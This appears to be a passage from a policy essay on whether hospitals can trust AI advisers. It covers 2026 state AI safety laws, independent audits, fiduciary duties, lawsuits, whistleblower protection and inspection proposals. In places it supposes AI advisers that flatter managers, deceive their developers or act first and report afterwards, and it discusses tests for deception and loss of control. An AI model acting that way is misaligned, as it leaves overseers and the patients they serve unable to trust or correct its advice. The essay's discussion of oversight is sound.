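Illinois's governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that made the state the first to require independent audits of these companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. One supporter, Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, said the bill "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure", as quoted in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*.

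People once said much the same about informed consent, and a similar reply applies. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including material the company has redacted for the public. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of the company receiving the report. The auditor can therefore verify what the company discloses, but readers mostly have to trust the auditor.

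The law gives the reader some grounds for trusting the auditor. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to technical experts in AI safety. The report must describe its methods, name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. A journalist or a rival expert could check some of this, even if the manager never did.

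But the company still chooses and pays its auditor. It may also restrict note-taking and make the auditor work on its premises. Few companies are large enough to need an audit, so an auditor known for being strict could quickly run out of clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related concern about a proposed federal testing scheme that would rely on private assessors. There are only about five frontier laboratories, and the paper suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent.

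The audit also covers the company's compliance with its legal duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, not the honesty of each model. If the framework commits the company to testing for deception, the auditor can check whether it ran the tests. A clean audit would then give the manager indirect evidence that someone had looked for bad values. It wouldn't show that the tests could detect them, just as the top rating of Paterson's NHS trust showed nothing about Paterson.

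### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want technology companies to have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put a client's interests first. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argued that people depend on online companies in a way similar to how they depend on doctors and lawyers. Users hand over sensitive information, can't see what the company does with it, and have to trust the company not to use it against them. *AI Loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) made a similar case for AI systems that act on a person's behalf. It urged designers to consider from the beginning whose interests a system serves, as they already do with fairness and transparency.

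Such a duty would deal well with the travel assistant that recommends hotels because they have paid its developer. The traveller would have a legal complaint even if the hotel was pleasant, because the developer had put its own interests ahead of hers. Unlike the three state laws, the duty might also let her bring the complaint herself.

Lina Khan and David Pozen set out the main objections in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe duties to it and its shareholders, which may conflict with a duty to users. The comparison with doctors also flatters companies whose business depends on selling access to their users. Khan and Pozen ask readers to imagine a doctor who makes most of his money by helping others market things to his patients. They also worry that talk of loyalty could distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limits on these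 companies' size or business models.

The conflict with shareholders is probably the easier objection to answer. Directors have to make money within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders, as safety rules do for a drug company. The objection about business models is more serious, but it applies more to a company that earns its money from advertising than to one that charges hospitals a subscription.

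Loyalty to the user can also conflict with other people's interests, a problem that is more pressing for AI advisers than for search engines. An adviser loyal only to the manager could harm the frail patients, just as one aligned only with him could. Doctors face milder versions of this conflict, but they also have professional duties to people other than whoever pays them. The same model may also advise two hospitals competing for the same agency nurses, or a husband and wife on opposite sides of a divorce. A law firm usually couldn't act for both spouses, but an AI company may advise opposing spouses every day without knowing it.

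Most importantly, the duty of loyalty would bind the company, not the model. It would give the company a strong reason not to deliberately train disloyalty into an adviser. But a company that sincerely wants a loyal adviser may still produce one that flatters its users. A duty of care, which requires reasonable testing, would do more to prevent that kind of failure than a duty of loyalty.

### Lawsuits

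Patients can sue surgeons for negligence, which gives surgeons a reason to be careful. Lawsuits can also produce evidence. Parents who sued over Alder Hey and the woman who sued over her son's birth in Lanarkshire put on record things that hospitals had not told them.

None of the three state laws lets someone harmed by an AI system sue for a violation of the law's safety rules. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. The laws leave other legal claims in place, so an injured person could still sue for negligence or over a defective product. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

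That argument would be strong in the case of the bed plan. A patient who fell on a weekend night would probably sue the hospital, which chose the rota. The hospital would then have to show that the adviser was defective, that a better one would have mentioned the missing nurse, and that the fall wouldn't have happened anyway. The developer could point to page 94. Liability works better when bad advice causes an obvious injury, such as a tenfold overdose, than when it slightly raises a risk for many people, which is a harm that bad values could easily cause.

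Unlike surgeons, developers have enough money and influence to help write the rules on their own liability. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) argues against the company's apparent interest in one respect. It proposes that complying with federal safety rules should not give a developer immunity from state-law claims, or even a presumption in its favour.

### Can insiders report?

Paterson's colleagues noticed problems that his patients couldn't see. Similarly, an AI company's employees can see failed tests, arguments about release dates and early versions of a model that customers never use. If they can speak up safely, outsiders have some protection against a company that hides what it knows.

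In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

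The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

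Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. An AI company has good reasons to control sensitive information, as a hospital does with patients' records, and someone who works on safety can still break a reasonable rule. But a rule broad enough to stop leaks can also stop warnings, and if employees can't tell whether their colleagues lost their jobs for leaking or for warning, the cautious ones will say less to evaluators, even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

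California's law might not have protected these conversations. In the text published by AGORA, SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of serious incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company who can act on the problem, but not to outside evaluators. A researcher who told METR about a worrying but less than catastrophic test result would have to look for protection elsewhere, such as in California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

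The law is fairly strong for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court deciding whether to issue a temporary order must consider the effect on other employees who might want to come forward. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois protects reports to much the same people and to its own emergency management agency. New York's law has no section on whistleblowers.

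Adding qualified outside evaluators to the protected list, with a duty to keep trade secrets confidential, would be a modest improvement. Evaluators depend on what employees tell them, so requiring outside evaluation makes little sense if employees are unsure whether they may speak frankly to the evaluator. Someone also has to act on the reports. Paterson's employer took eight years to suspend him after his colleagues raised concerns.

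### Inspectors and the charge of capture

Anthropic used to favour laws that mainly required companies to publish information, and it supported all three state laws. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that such laws were no longer enough. He cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had disrupted cybersecurity around the world. He called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that developers should publish regular reports on their overall risks and engage at least one independent evaluator.

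Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The evaluators inside laboratories are the part of this plan closest to what O'Neill calls intelligent accountability. They would see how the company works over months, and could ask why it had dropped a test or overruled a warning. They might have questioned, for example, Anthropic's decision to release Mythos 5 without training it to respect limits. They would need to avoid becoming too friendly with the people they inspect, perhaps by moving between companies every year or two.

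It also matters whether an institution can block an AI adviser, as a licensing board can stop a surgeon from practising. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that under the proposed federal scheme, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't stop a company from releasing them. If the centre missed its deadline, the company could go ahead, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the centre's staff and equipment.

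David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to the December 2026 Axios article *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, or frightening scenarios as marketing.

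The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic can afford evaluators and compliance lawyers more easily than a new rival can, and a company that helps design an inspection will tend to prefer one it expects to pass. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Their support makes it less likely that the policy would benefit Anthropic alone, but established companies could all gain from keeping newcomers out.

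However, a proposal can serve its author's interests and still be right. A surgeon earns money from the operations he recommends, and some of his patients need them. The sensible response is to get a second opinion, which here would mean having people with no stake in the companies write the tests and choose the inspectors. Lawmakers could also reduce the danger to competition by applying the rules only to the most capable models, as the states already do with their thresholds for revenue and computing power. If Sacks objects to companies having too much influence over their regulators, that is a better argument for a government inspectorate than for no inspection.

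Even an excellent inspectorate would give the manager little direct evidence about his adviser. The four risks in Anthropic's proposals don't include giving a hospital biased advice. Tests for loss of control are the most relevant, since a model that deceives its developers about large matters is hard to trust on small ones. But a model could pass those tests and still tell managers what they like to hear. For everyday advice, a hospital regulator that tested advisers on realistic plans and published how often they made serious omissions would be much more useful to the manager than anything in these laws.

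### Could the public agree first?

O'Neill suggested that the public might first approve a complicated system for handling data, so that each person's consent could be more limited. The same approach could help people who have to approve AI advice. If a legislature or regulator decided which decisions hospitals may hand to AI advisers, what the advisers must disclose and who checks them, the manager would have less to work out himself.

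A public decision about how much risk is acceptable may suit the manager's case better than it suits medical consent, because the patients on a ward share one rota and can't each choose their own. Such a decision could have an authority over them that the manager's signature lacks.

The three state laws are public decisions of a sort, since elected legislators passed them, but they cover how companies should handle catastrophes, not whether hospitals may let AI systems write their rotas. The legislators also relied partly on the industry's account of itself, much as Iceland's parliament did with its genetic database. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers had already made published safety frameworks a best practice, but not all companies report enough.

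The public would also be agreeing to AI advisers as they were described, just as a patient agrees to a treatment as it was described. People who accepted hospital advisers in 2026 because a nurse checked every recommendation wouldn't have agreed to the advisers of 2028, which might act first and report afterwards. California has made a small provision for such changes by requiring a state department to recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions. That keeps the definitions current, but it doesn't require anyone to ask the public whether they still agree.

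Public agreement works best when it produces a rule that people can check without trusting the adviser. Since 2004, California has required hospitals to keep a minimum ratio of nurses to patients, including at night and at weekends. Where such a rule covers the ward for frail elderly patients, the manager can compare the rota with the legal minimum without knowing why the adviser cut a nurse or whether its summary was candid. The nurse on duty that night can make the same check.
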